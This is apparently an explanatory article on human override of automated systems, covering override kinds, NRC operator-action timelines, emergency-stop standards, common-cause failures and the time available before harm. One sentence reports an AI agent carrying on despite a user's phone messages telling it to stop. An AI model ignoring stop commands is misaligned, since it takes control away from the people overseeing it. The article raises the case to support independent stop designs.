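# Human override of automated systems: whether a person can reach the controls and has time to use them

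## What an override is and the two questions to ask of it

An override is a human action that stops, changes or takes over what an automated system is doing. Escalators, airliners, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, cars with driver assistance and trading programs all have some means of override, and so do many AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions. Designers include it because automation breaks down and sometimes encounters situations that nobody foresaw. Often the override is a convenience, but in other cases the argument that a system is safe depends on a person stepping in. The override is then a credited action, and the argument fails if the person acts too late or not at all.

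The American nuclear industry provides an unusually clear example. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to keep such cables apart. A plant could use a three-hour fire barrier, or combine fire detectors and automatic extinguishing with either a one-hour barrier or a clear distance of more than six metres. In the early 1990s problems emerged with Thermo-Lag, a material many plants had used for their barriers, and inspectors later found plants that had neither replaced it nor separated the cables. Some of these relied instead on workers who, in a fire, would walk to a valve or breaker and set it by hand. The NRC accepted that this could be good enough under certain conditions. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a guide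 for its reviewers also known as NUREG-1852, sets out how to judge such actions.

### Kinds of override

Stopping a system ends what it is doing, as when a passenger presses the red button at the foot of an escalator. An emergency stop is an override that only halts the system, through a control that people can find and use quickly. A pause halts the system but leaves it ready to carry on from the same point, as when a cook opens the microwave door, stirs the dish and starts the oven again. A veto blocks something the system has announced but not yet done. For example, some watches detect a hard fall and call the emergency services after a countdown unless the wearer cancels the call. Correcting a system means changing a setting or a result while leaving the automation running, such as by turning up a thermostat. In a takeover, the person takes control from the automation, whether or not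 the system issued a request. A driver using cruise control who touches the brake has taken over control of the car's speed.

The person's task differs a good deal between these kinds of override. Someone who presses a stop button need only recognise that something is wrong, provided that the halted system is in a safe state, meaning that people can leave it there without causing the harm in question. An escalator reaches such a state within a second or two. An airliner at cruising height has none, so its pilots must take over and keep flying. Someone who makes a correction must know the right value. Someone with a veto must use it before a deadline. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-step scale that starts at fully manual work. At the sixth step, the computer allows the human a limited time to veto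 before it acts, so a person who has not noticed the announcement has in effect approved the action.

Usage varies between fields. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), distinguishes disengaging an autopilot from overriding it, which means applying force to the flight controls while the autopilot is engaged. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the autopilot must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies this force. Disengaging the autopilot and applying force against it are both overrides in the wide sense. For AI systems, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "intervention" more broadly still, to include flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the model. These actions may prevent the next harm, but they are overrides only if they also change what the system is doing now.

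### The control question and the time question

An override can prevent harm only if the answer to two questions is yes. The control question is whether a working control is within the person's reach, and the time question is whether the person can complete the action in time.

People often get the control question wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for means of influence that only seem to make a difference, such as a malfunctioning stop button or a workplace where, by default, nobody takes the person's actions into account. It distinguishes these from options that are real but unattractive, such as a button that halts an entire production line. The EU's AI Act lists a stop button among the means of overseeing high-risk systems, but the presence of a button is little evidence of control until someone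 has pressed it and watched what happens.

Pseudo-options can be institutional too. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

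Whether a person can reach a control has to be judged from where they are and what they are already doing. The FAA guidance on the autopilot disconnect button is a good example of a concrete standard. The button must be on each pilot's control wheel, and the pilot should be able to find it without looking and press it without shifting grip.

Whether a person has time to use the controls depends partly on how quickly they can notice that something is happening, understand it, and decide what to do before acting. These mental steps are harder to observe than the action itself and can easily take longer. Automation also creates conditions that slow them. The FAA's human factors standard on automation warns that users cannot sustain awareness of a system's state passively, and that less active involvement may lengthen their response in an emergency. A person who has been watching automation and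 no longer knows well what it is doing is "out of the loop." Lack of diligence only partly explains this. Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. Improving the automation can therefore make the override slower on the rare occasions when someone needs it.

The two questions overlap on distance, because a control at the far end of a hall exists but takes time to reach. Sterz and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the option to override lasts a split second, so the person may be unable to press the button at all and effectively have no control. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, combines time and space with other limits: ideally, control passes to the person within reasonable time,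 space, energy and complexity.

### The timeline

Whether a person has time to use the controls can be calculated once four moments are placed on a timeline. The NRC developed this timeline for fires in nuclear plants, but nothing in it is specific to fires.

- T0 is the cue, the first signal from which a person could know that action is needed. It may be an alarm, a gauge, or something a worker sees on a round.
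- T1 is the moment when diagnosis is complete: the person has worked out what is happening and decided what to do.
- T2 is the moment when the action is complete.
- T3 is the last useful moment, after which even a completed action no longer prevents the harm.

Three quantities follow:

time available = T3 − T0

time required = T2 − T0

time margin = T3 − T2 = time available − time required

Suppose a high-level alarm sounds in a control room, and a tank will overflow unless the operator closes its valve within 20 minutes. The operator needs 5 minutes to establish which tank is filling and another 7 to reach the valve and close it. The time available is 20 minutes and the time required is 12, which leaves a margin of 8. Now suppose someone had set the level sensor higher, so that the alarm sounded 10 minutes later. The deadline for closing the valve would not change, so the time available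 would drop to 10 minutes and the margin to minus 2. The operator would be as quick as before but could no longer prevent the overflow.

As the example shows, the timeline starts with the cue, not the hazard. In the NRC diagram, the fire grows undetected for a while before T0, and nobody can use that time to respond. The time it takes someone to notice the cue comes after T0, because the clock starts when the cue appears, whether or not anyone is looking at it.

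The time from T1 to T2 is also longer than the word "action" suggests. The NRC includes the time spent fetching procedures, tools and protective clothing, getting instructions from the control room, travelling to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action has worked. T3 may come some time before the harm. If a machine coasts for three seconds after someone cuts the power, that person must cut it at least three seconds before the harm would occur.

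The NRC criterion is that T2 plus an allowance for uncertainty must come no later than T3, since a margin of zero would leave no room for error. The size of the allowance is disputed. An expert exercise for the Commission arrived at a factor of two, but the guide does not require it.

### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC calls an action feasible if analysis and demonstration show that people can perform it within the time available. It calls the action reliable if different crews can do this repeatedly, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high rate of success. Many feasible actions are not reliable, such as the guide's example of an action that succeeds within the time available on one attempt out of three.

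One successful trial therefore shows only that an action is feasible. A timed trial gives a single value of T2, from one crew on one day, whereas reliability depends on the whole spread of values that T2 might take. An action that crews complete in time on only half of all occasions has an even chance of passing a single trial, and the record of that pass will look the same as the record for an action that never fails.

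Assessors also have reason to expect the real event to go worse than the trial. The NRC notes that in a real fire a door may be locked or a handwheel stiff, smoke and noise may slow people down, and a needed worker may be on the opposite side of the plant. Crews differ in strength, memory and how well they tolerate breathing apparatus. In a trial held while the reactor is at power, operators may only be able to mimic turning a valve. T3 also varies, because a fast, energetic fire destroys equipment sooner than a slow one. Trials are still useful because they give the assessor a measured time, to which the assessor adds an allowance for everything the trial left out.

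The NRC gives more weight to a failed trial, which it takes as a sign that the action is not feasible. The plant can then shorten the route, store the equipment where the work will take place, divide the task among more people, or show that the estimate of the time available was too pessimistic. If none of these works, the plant has to go back to barriers, detectors and automatic extinguishing.

### What the two questions leave out

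Philosophers and psychologists have approached the same problem from the side of the person. Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who oversees a system is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do about it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through;
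- fitting intentions, the will to do the job properly.

The control question tests for causal power. The time question covers epistemic access, since noticing and understanding fill most of the interval from T0 to T1. It also adds at least a partial standard for how much is enough, which the four conditions lack. Sterz and colleagues say that "sufficient" is vague and that they will not settle how much it requires. For an override with a deadline, the person must know enough, early enough, for T2 to fall before T3.

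The two questions only partly cover self-control. The paper's example is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal mind wanders. Wandering attention lengthens the time the person needs, so in principle it belongs in the calculation. But a volunteer in a twenty-minute trial is alert, so the assessor will not see the effect unless the trial reproduces the dullness or the night shift.

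The two questions leave out fitting intentions. A person may have a working button within reach, have ample time and fully understand what is going wrong, and still not press it. Operators rarely hold back out of malice. More often, as the EDPS describes, they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues add that people who must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone because they lack an explanation they could defend. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, argue that effective oversight requires sustained motivation as well as understanding and control, and that the design of the overseer's job, on which motivation partly depends, has been overlooked. An assessor who relies on the two questions alone can therefore pass an override that nobody dares to use.

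The four conditions also affect who is to blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make a person morally responsible for preventing the harm, so a person is not responsible if the control does not work or the deadline passes before anyone could act. Organisations do not always see it that way, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

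### The assessor's record

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting the tasks, technology, personnel and organisation of a whole oversight arrangement. Six entries are enough for a single override: the hazard, the cue, the person, the control, the deadline and the evidence. The assessor fills in one record for each hazard, even when several hazards share a control.

To see why, imagine a conveyor belt in a parcel depot with a stop cord along its side (the figures are invented). The belt runs at half a metre per second, and when someone pulls the cord, it takes two seconds and another half metre to stop. An attendant sorts parcels six metres from the cord. Two things can go wrong. Parcels can jam at the mouth of a chute and pile up until, 40 seconds later, they topple onto a walkway below. Or the attendant, reaching across to free a parcel, can catch a sleeve in the belt with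 one hand 40 centimetres from a roller.

| Entry | Parcels fall on the walkway | Roller draws in a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Jammed parcels topple onto people below | Belt carries the caught sleeve to the roller |
| Cue (T0) | Buzzer, 5 seconds after the jam begins | Tug on the sleeve |
| Person | Attendant, busy sorting, 6 metres from the cord | Attendant, with one hand free |
| Control | Stop cord, working when last pulled | The same cord, if the free hand can reach it |
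| Deadline (T3) | 33 seconds after the cue | 0.2 seconds before the cue |
| Evidence | One timed trial, day shift: T1 at 8 seconds, T2 at 15 | Belt speed and measured stopping distance |

For the falling parcels, the deadline is 33 seconds, which is the original 40 less the five before the buzzer sounds and the two the belt takes to run down. The time required is 15 seconds, which leaves a margin of 18, so the action is feasible. One daytime trial does not show that it is reliable. The assessor would want to see other attendants do it at night, with the depot as noisy as usual and trolleys parked where people normally leave them. The assessor might also ask what happens to an attendant who stops the belt for a jam that would have cleared by itself. If the supervisor deducts the lost minutes from a bonus, that belongs in the entry for the person.

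In the caught-sleeve example, a belt that travels 50 centimetres while stopping will carry the hand across a 40-centimetre gap to the roller, even if someone pulls the cord at the instant of the tug. T3 lies before T0, and no training or quickness can change that. The cord may still limit the injury, but the safety argument for that roller has to rest on a fixed guard that keeps hands away from it.

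## Providing an override that works and can be reached

The assessor at the parcel depot recorded the stop cord as "working when last pulled". A cord can pass a test on a quiet morning and still fail in an emergency. The belt may run on too long after the cord is pulled, the cord may depend on the controller that has just failed, and the next attendant may be too short to reach it or wearing gloves too thick to grip it.

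### What a stop does to the power

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the machine's power. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies to a robot arm:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control, then removes the power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

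Once a switch has broken the circuit, a Category 0 stop doesn't depend on any drive or program. But a motor without power cannot brake, so Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop. Suppose a carriage on a level track is moving at 2 metres per second (the figures are invented). If friction alone slows it by 0.5 metres per second every second, it stops in 4 seconds and travels 4 metres. If the motor brakes it eight times as hard, it stops in half a second and travels half a metre. If someone is walking towards the track and the carriage must be at rest when they arrive, the last useful moment, T3, is 3.5 seconds earlier when the power is cut at once than when the motor brakes.

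Gravity can make an immediate power cut more dangerous. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop even after a safe shutdown of its compressed air. A brake helps only once it grips, and a freely falling load drops about 5 centimetres in the first tenth of a second and 20 in the first two tenths, which is enough to crush a hand. ISO's emergency-stop standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place and may have to stay on during the stop. An electromagnetic chuck that lost its current while the spindle was still turning could throw the workpiece across the room.

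Category 1 avoids these dangers as long as the drive works. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes the controlled braking in such a stop as "not safety-relevant", so designers cannot rely on it in a safety argument for that equipment. They often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed down. With a one-second timer and a drive that fails to brake, the carriage covers 2 metres at full speed and then coasts for another 4, so it stops further away than it would after a category 0 stop. The designer has to weigh the harm from coasting at every category 0 stop against the harm from the drive failing during a category 1 stop.

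ISO leaves that choice to the risk assessment but allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Category 2 suits ordinary interruptions, such as holding an arm still while a worker loads a part. The motors still have power and could move again, so the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

### The rules for an emergency stop

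Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and in every operating mode. It must take priority over all other functions, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or suppressing a fire. If halting would leave someone pinned, the emergency stop may also reverse the motion.

The stop must also last. An emergency-stop button latches, meaning it stays in when pressed. Until someone deliberately releases it, no start command from any panel may restart what it has stopped. Releasing the button must not start the machine, only permit a separate start command, because the person releasing it may not be able to see a colleague at the far end of the line. The European Union also requires that the button be unable to latch without sending the stop command. Otherwise someone could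 press it, feel it click into place and turn to help an injured person while the machine kept running.

Under another ISO rule, nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button. If an operator must first work out whether a stop will drop a load, that diagnosis lengthens the interval from T0 to T1.

The same concern applies to the span of control, the part of the machinery that one button stops. By default, each button stops the whole machine. A designer may divide a long line into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, but people must then be able to tell which button belongs to which hazard. Adding sections keeps more of the line running during a stop, but makes it harder to choose the right button in an emergency.

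Both ISO and the European Union treat the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other safeguards, so the depot's roller needs its guard even if its stop cord works well. Neither requires an emergency stop on a machine where it would not reduce the risk.

### Enabling devices

An emergency stop protects people only if somebody activates it, whereas an enabling device lets the machine move only while a person holds a switch, so letting go stops it. Technicians use an enabling device when they stand inside a robot's guarded area to teach the arm a new path with a handheld control box called a teach pendant.

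The switch has three positions. When the technician is not touching it, the arm cannot move. Light pressure moves the switch to the middle position, which permits movement, although the technician still has to command the movement separately. Hard pressure moves it to the third position, which stops the arm again. The third position is necessary because a frightened person, or one receiving an electric shock, may clench the hand instead of opening it. After a hard squeeze, the technician must let go completely before the middle position works again, because otherwise the arm could start moving as the grip relaxed.

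ISO 10218:2025, the current two-part standard for industrial robots and the installations around them, replaced the 2011 edition. It retains the three-position device for manual operation inside the guarded area and limits speed during that operation to 250 millimetres per second. At that speed, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres in the half second a startled person might take to react. A more general European Union rule applies when a machine must run with a guard open. The mode selector must then disable all other modes and allow hazardous functions only in reduced-risk conditions, through controls that a person has to keep operating.

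These devices protect only the people holding them, so a second technician in the cell needs one too. Taping the switch in the middle position removes the protection, but the pendant still looks normal.

### Editions and dates

The requirements for an override are spread across many documents. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) builds a single classification from 361 requirements extracted from 14 standards, reports and papers. It places override among the properties that designers build into a system from the start, separate from the commands that pass between person and robot during the work. Even the basic electrical standard, IEC 60204-1 (IEC, 2016), refers readers to ISO 13850 for emergency operations, another standard for wireless control, and three more for what control functions must do when something fails.

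ISO 13850:2015 is still in force, although ISO has had it under periodic review since October 2025. It cites the 2005 edition of IEC 60947-5-5, which covers the latching button itself, and because the reference is dated, only that edition applies. IEC (2026) has since revised IEC 60947-5-5, so a designer who buys a button built to the new edition should check which edition the declaration of conformity names.

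The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Older guides may give the date as 14 January, which a comparison by IBF Solutions shows the EU later corrected. For machines that contain AI, the law changed again on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will move from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt the act making this transfer. Until then, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards written for the AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation's own requirements on stopping and control apply in full from January 2027.

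### Whether the control works after the automation has failed

People often need an override because something in the automation has broken, and the same fault may have disabled the override. The NRC treats a switch as available only if everything it depends on is also available, including electrical power, the signal, cables, and any cooling, ventilation or compressed air that the equipment needs.

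An example from the NRC shows how a failure in an automatic control can also disable the manual one. Some valves in nuclear plants have a motor, but operators can also turn them by hand. If a fire damages a cable, current can reach a control wire that should be dead, a fault known as a hot short, and the motor may start to run. If the plant has bypassed the device that protects the motor from overload, the motor can force the valve so hard that nobody can move it by hand afterwards. If the device is active, it may trip and cut off the motor's power, but the operator then has a better chance of turning the valve by hand. An assessor who looked only at the wiring diagram would have counted the handwheel as independent of the automatic control, since it needs no electricity.

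Displays that rely on the same signal can fail together. In some reactors, one pressure signal feeds both the pressure reading and the calculation of how far the water is below boiling point. If the signal is wrong, both readings are wrong, but they may look normal because they agree. The NRC wants operators to have other indications that do not share the fault, or a colleague who can go and look at the equipment. It also warns about changes that set off no alarm, such as a valve closing unexpectedly when the only sign is one small lamp going out and another coming on.

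A short calculation shows how much a shared part can matter. Let *q* be the probability that the override fails for reasons of its own, and let *c* be the share of automation failures that also disable the override. Once the automation has failed, the probability that the override fails too is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

Suppose a button fails on one press in a thousand, so *q* is 0.001. If the button shares nothing with the automation, *c* is zero, and the chance that the button fails when the automation has failed is also 0.001. If one automation failure in ten also disables the button, that chance rises to about 0.101, roughly a hundred times higher. Thousands of successful presses while the automation is working would not reveal this, because they measure *q*, not *c*.

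To reduce *c*, designers can separate the parts. The European Union requires this for self-propelled machinery where safety demands it. The driver must have an emergency device with a fully independent and easily accessible control in case the main brake control fails or loses its energy supply. Designers can also arrange the circuit so that a loss of power stops the machine. Current flows through the stop button's closed contacts while the machine runs, and pressing the button or cutting the wire interrupts it. According to guidance on the European Commission's website, electrical switches in emergency-stop devices should have direct opening action, which means the push of the hand forces the contacts apart without relying on a spring.

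The Machinery Regulation also covers failures of the power supply and the network, which must not prevent a stop that someone has already commanded or impede the automatic or manual stopping of moving parts. The emergency stop must be operational at all times, though the regulation largely leaves the designer to decide how. A wireless stop button that loses its connection is useless unless the machine stops when the signal is lost. The regulation requires this of remote-controlled machinery, which must stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a set time. Autonomous mobile machines must likewise be unable to operate when the function that lets a remote supervisor watch and stop them is inactive.

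A software stop command can fail if the agent itself has to read and obey it, because the command then depends on almost all the same parts as the system it is meant to stop. One user found that an AI agent carried on despite messages from a phone telling it to stop. A machine can be designed to stop when it loses contact with its operator, but then every gap in radio coverage halts it. This design is wrong for systems that are not safe when halted, such as aircraft, which need a second source of power for their controls.

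### Getting to the control

A person must first be able to find the control. The European Union requires controls to be clearly visible and identifiable, and placed so that people can use them "without hesitation or loss of time". Most must be outside the danger zone, but emergency stops and teach pendants may be inside it because the person in danger may be there. If a machine has several control positions, using one must disable the others, except for their stop controls.

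Controls must also be positioned so that people of different sizes can reach them. The usual recommendation is to mount a hand-operated emergency stop 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor or platform. For large aircraft, section 25.777 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires that crew members between 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches tall (about 1.57 to 1.91 metres) be able to move each control fully with seat belt and shoulder harness fastened. A designer can test this by seating one person at each end of that range. Distance from the hazard also matters, and ISO 13855 gives a method for calculating how far safeguards should be from moving parts.

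If the control is in another room, the override also depends on the route to it. The NRC asks whether the usual way may be blocked and whether the fire could affect security doors, either physically or through their power supply. It lists what a worker may need on arrival: keys, a torch, a ladder, a device for turning a stiff valve, or a special tool for withdrawing an electrical breaker. Each must have a fixed place that the workers know, and someone must check regularly that it is still there. The worker also needs a safe way out. The NRC generally gives no credit for an action at a place exposed to the fire, even if a determined person could probably carry it out.

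Protective equipment can make a reachable control hard to use. Gloves reduce dexterity, and breathing apparatus narrows the wearer's view and muffles speech. A worker who depends on radio instructions may have to return to clear air to hear them. The NRC accepts communication through breathing apparatus only if trained workers have demonstrated it.

Making a control easy to reach also makes it easy to hit by accident. A button beside a busy aisle may stop the line whenever a trolley brushes against it, and staff may then disable it. ISO permits a protective shroud. A raised collar keeps off hips and trolleys but leaves room for a palm. A hinged lid protects better, but the person has to lift it before pressing, which fits poorly with the requirement for a single action. The designer should test the collar with the thickest glove anyone on site wears.

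### How much force it takes

For large aircraft with a conventional control wheel, section 25.143 of the same US code sets the greatest forces that a pilot may have to apply. They appear here in newtons, converted from pounds:

| Kind of force | Pitch (nose up or down) | Roll | Yaw (pedals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, two hands available | 334 | 222 | – |
| Brief, one hand available | 222 | 111 | – |
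| Brief, by foot | – | – | 667 |
| Prolonged | 44 | 22 | 89 |

The largest permitted pull on the wheel is about the force needed to lift 34 kilograms. The limit for a force that the pilot has to sustain is less than a seventh of that, so a person who can override the system for a few seconds may be unable to do so for ten minutes. The code does not specify the pilot's strength beyond requiring that changing from one flight condition to another should not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

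The brief limits also assume that the aircraft starts in trim, or nearly so, meaning that it flies steadily without a constant push on the controls. Automation that has gone wrong may have left it far out of trim. The table also covers only the control wheel and pedals, so it sets no limit for a separate device such as the Boeing 737 MAX's manual trim wheel, which air loads can make very hard to turn.

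UN Regulation 79 limits the force a driver needs to override automated lane keeping to 50 newtons at the steering wheel, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Once the power assistance has failed, it allows steering forces of up to 300 newtons in a passenger car and 450 in the heaviest lorries. A test of whether drivers can override the working system therefore doesn't show whether they can steer after the assistance fails. The regulation does not tie these limits to drivers of any particular age, sex or level of strength.

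Even if a control meets a force limit, some people who may need it might be unable to move it. The assessor has to find the weakest person on the rota and have them try the control in the posture and clothing the job involves. The trial has to last as long as the real action, because closing a valve that takes sixty turns requires endurance as well as strength.

### A pause beside the stop

An emergency stop can be too drastic for the problem. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people tend to avoid a stop that leads to a costly interruption and an awkward restart, and instead let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. Herrmann proposes also offering a temporary intervention, after which the automation takes over again.

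Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in lorries. When a car joins a motorway just in front of a lorry, the assistant may brake even though the driver sees no need. Some drivers switch it off at junctions and then forget to switch it on again, which leaves them without its protection in the next traffic jam. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it comes back on. In other cases, the person might steer by hand for a while or change a threshold just once. He ranks such interventions by the mental effort they require, and pausing and resuming requires the least.

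The argument applies to the parcel attendant whose supervisor deducts lost minutes from a bonus. If the only available control halts the whole depot, the attendant will hesitate. A control that stops one belt for thirty seconds would probably be used more. Herrmann derived the ranking by analysis and did not test it experimentally. It is still unclear whether people given a pause button intervene sooner or more wisely.

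Automatic resumption also brings back a danger that ISO's emergency-stop rules remove by requiring a stopped machine to stay stopped until a person decides otherwise. The preset time is hard to choose. A ten-second pause may be too short for a long junction, since a lorry at 80 kilometres per hour covers only 222 metres in that time, but a thirty-second pause leaves the lorry without the assistant for 667 metres. If a worker has climbed onto the paused belt to free a parcel, any preset time could be too short. A pause should therefore end by itself only where the returning automation cannot hurt the person who asked for the pause.

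With a second button, someone in a hurry may press the pause when the situation calls for a full stop. The system also stays active in the background during a pause, so the pause depends on working software. Herrmann even allows the system to end an intervention by itself if the intervention might lead to danger. This may be sensible when a driver has misjudged the road, but it also lets the system override the person when the system is wrong. The European Union is stricter about autonomous mobile machinery. A remote supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and so may not adjust its thresholds. These are good reasons to keep the emergency stop as a separate control and to label the pause clearly.

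### Buttons and screens

Many newer systems put their controls on touchscreens, which are cheap to change and can hold any number of functions. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bring Buttons Back* that this makes automation harder to understand and override. In the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, menus hid the steering and throttle controls, and the crew acted late and in ways they did not intend. In 2024, owners of the Volkswagen ID.4 reported unintended acceleration caused by touch-sensitive controls on the steering wheel. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, has announced that vehicles need physical controls for selected essential functions to earn its highest rating.

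A plausible explanation for these cases is that a person can find a button and feel it move without looking. On a touchscreen, they may have to look for the control, touch it, and look somewhere else to see the result. Goedicke and colleagues cite research in which this separation between control and result increased mental load and slowed reactions.

These cases are only limited evidence against screens. The crew of the McCain also lacked training, so the screen was only part of the problem. The Volkswagen controls were on the steering wheel, so they are evidence against touch-sensitive surfaces in general more than against screens. A screen can also show a diagram of the plant or explain an alarm, which a row of buttons cannot. The usual compromise is to use the screen for information and settings and a separate button for the stop.

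Goedicke and colleagues want to go further, with physical controls that the automation can move. A light switch would flip when the system turned off the lamp, so its position always showed whether the lamp was on. A button for connecting a generator to the grid would resist the operator's finger until the generator was in step with the grid. The idea is still a concept with early prototypes, and the paper offers no evidence yet that such controls improve performance.

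For an emergency stop, some of these behaviours would be mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a chemical plant keeps a cover over the stop button and opens it when conditions become unstable, which would draw the operator's attention at a useful moment. However, the cover opens only if the sensors detect the instability, and a person may want the button because the sensors have missed it. Unless the operator can easily open the cover by hand, the design conflicts with ISO's rule that the stop must be available at all times. A stop button that the system could release would break the rule that only a person may reset it. A motor inside the button also adds a part that can jam.

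A physical button may not be an independent override, because many buttons only send a message to the same computer that runs the screen. An assessor has to trace the wiring to find out.

### Inspecting the override

The inspection below begins with checks that cannot hurt anyone. The assessor traces the connections before disabling any of them, and keeps people out of the danger zone whenever the machine moves. Each step can reveal a fault that earlier steps would miss.

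| Step | Fault that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. From the normal working position, ask someone who works there to point to the control and say what it stops. | A hidden control, or a span of control that the staff misunderstand |
| 2. Go to the control in full working gear, then repeat the trip with the usual route closed. | A locked door, a missing key or ladder, or a single route that the hazard itself could block |
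| 3. With the machine isolated, have the smallest and weakest expected users operate the control. | Excessive force, or a shroud too narrow for a gloved hand |
| 4. Run the machine at full speed and load, trigger the stop in each operating mode, and measure the time and distance to rest. | A mode that disables the stop, a worn brake, or linked equipment that keeps running |
| 5. Look at what the stop has released or left unsupported. | A sagging axis or a loose workpiece, which may call for a different stop category |
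| 6. With the button latched, try every start control. Then release the button and wait. | A panel that can still start the machine, or a restart on reset |
| 7. Trace the control's power, signals, software and displays, and mark everything that it shares with the automation. | A common supply, cable, network or computer |
| 8. Where it is safe, disable each shared part in turn and trigger the stop again. | A stop that works only while the automation does |
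| 9. Compare every display with the machine itself. | A screen that shows the command instead of the actual state |
| 10. If there is a pause, let it run out with a dummy or a test obstacle in the way. | A machine that resumes although the reason for the pause is still there |

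## Calculating the time available before harm

An override that passes this inspection works and can be reached, but the person may still have too little time to use it. To calculate the time available, the assessor takes the moment of harm and subtracts the time the system takes to respond to the control. This gives T3, and the time available is the interval from the cue to T3. This interval doesn't depend on how quickly anyone acts, so the assessor can calculate it before timing anyone.

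### Working back from the harm

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and a warning sounds at once. At constant speed, the car would hit the obstacle after 120 ÷ 30 = 4 seconds. The driver has much less time than that, because the car needs room to stop. If the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is

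*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 30² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres

That leaves 56 metres to cover at full speed, so T3 comes about 1.9 seconds after the warning. Assessors often forget the stopping distance, which here would double their estimate of the time the driver has.

The deduction for braking should be half the stopping time, because braking also delays the impact. A vehicle that brakes evenly covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The car takes 30 ÷ 7 = 4.3 seconds to stop, so the deduction is 2.1 seconds. Subtracting the full 4.3 seconds from 4 seconds would wrongly suggest that the driver was too late from the start. Working in distances avoids this error.

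Small changes in the assumptions can remove most of the 1.9 seconds. If the warning sounds half a second after detection, the driver has 1.4 seconds. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 112.5 metres to stop, and the driver has a quarter of a second.

T3 also depends on which harm the assessor has in mind. A driver who brakes one second after T3 still hits the obstacle, but at about 20 metres per second instead of 30, with less than half the energy. The slower impact may save a life, but it doesn't support a safety argument that credits the driver with preventing the collision.

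### Starting the clock at the cue

Suppose a storage tank fills at 0.5 percent of its capacity per minute. An alarm sounds when the tank is 85 percent full, so it overflows 30 minutes later. If the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close, the last moment to start closing it (T3) is 28 minutes after the alarm. Deducting the full 2 minutes slightly underestimates the time available, because the flow weakens as the valve closes.

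Now suppose the fault that causes the overflow occurred when the tank was 60 percent full. The tank overflows 80 minutes after the fault, but the alarm doesn't go off until 50 minutes after it. An assessor who counts from the fault will calculate that the operator has 78 minutes to act, when the operator has only 28.

The control-room screen may have shown the level rising all along, but this counts as a cue only if the operator could have learned from it that something was wrong. A reading of 70 percent looks the same during a normal filling as during a faulty one, so it gives no reason to act. If the screen also showed that the planned delivery had ended and the level was still rising, T0 could be earlier than the alarm.

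Some faults also remove the cue. If the level sensor sticks at 80 percent, the alarm never sounds, and the first sign may be liquid running down the side of the tank. T0 then comes after T3, as it did for the caught sleeve.

### Process safety time and alarm settings

Engineers in the process industries use the term "process safety time" for the interval before harm. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, defines it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety system did not act. In the tank example, that is 80 minutes. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) uses the same term for the time available to the operator, which depends on the alarm level and is 30 minutes in this example. A figure for process safety time is therefore ambiguous unless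 its starting point is given.

The alarm setting determines how much of the interval is left for the operator. In this tank, raising the setting by one percentage point leaves 2 minutes less. Bridges, a process-safety consultant, recommends allowing the operator no more than half of the process safety time to diagnose the problem, make the change and get to safety. This allowance should be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to investigate in the plant, and more than 5 minutes if all the work is in the control room. The table applies these rules to the tank.

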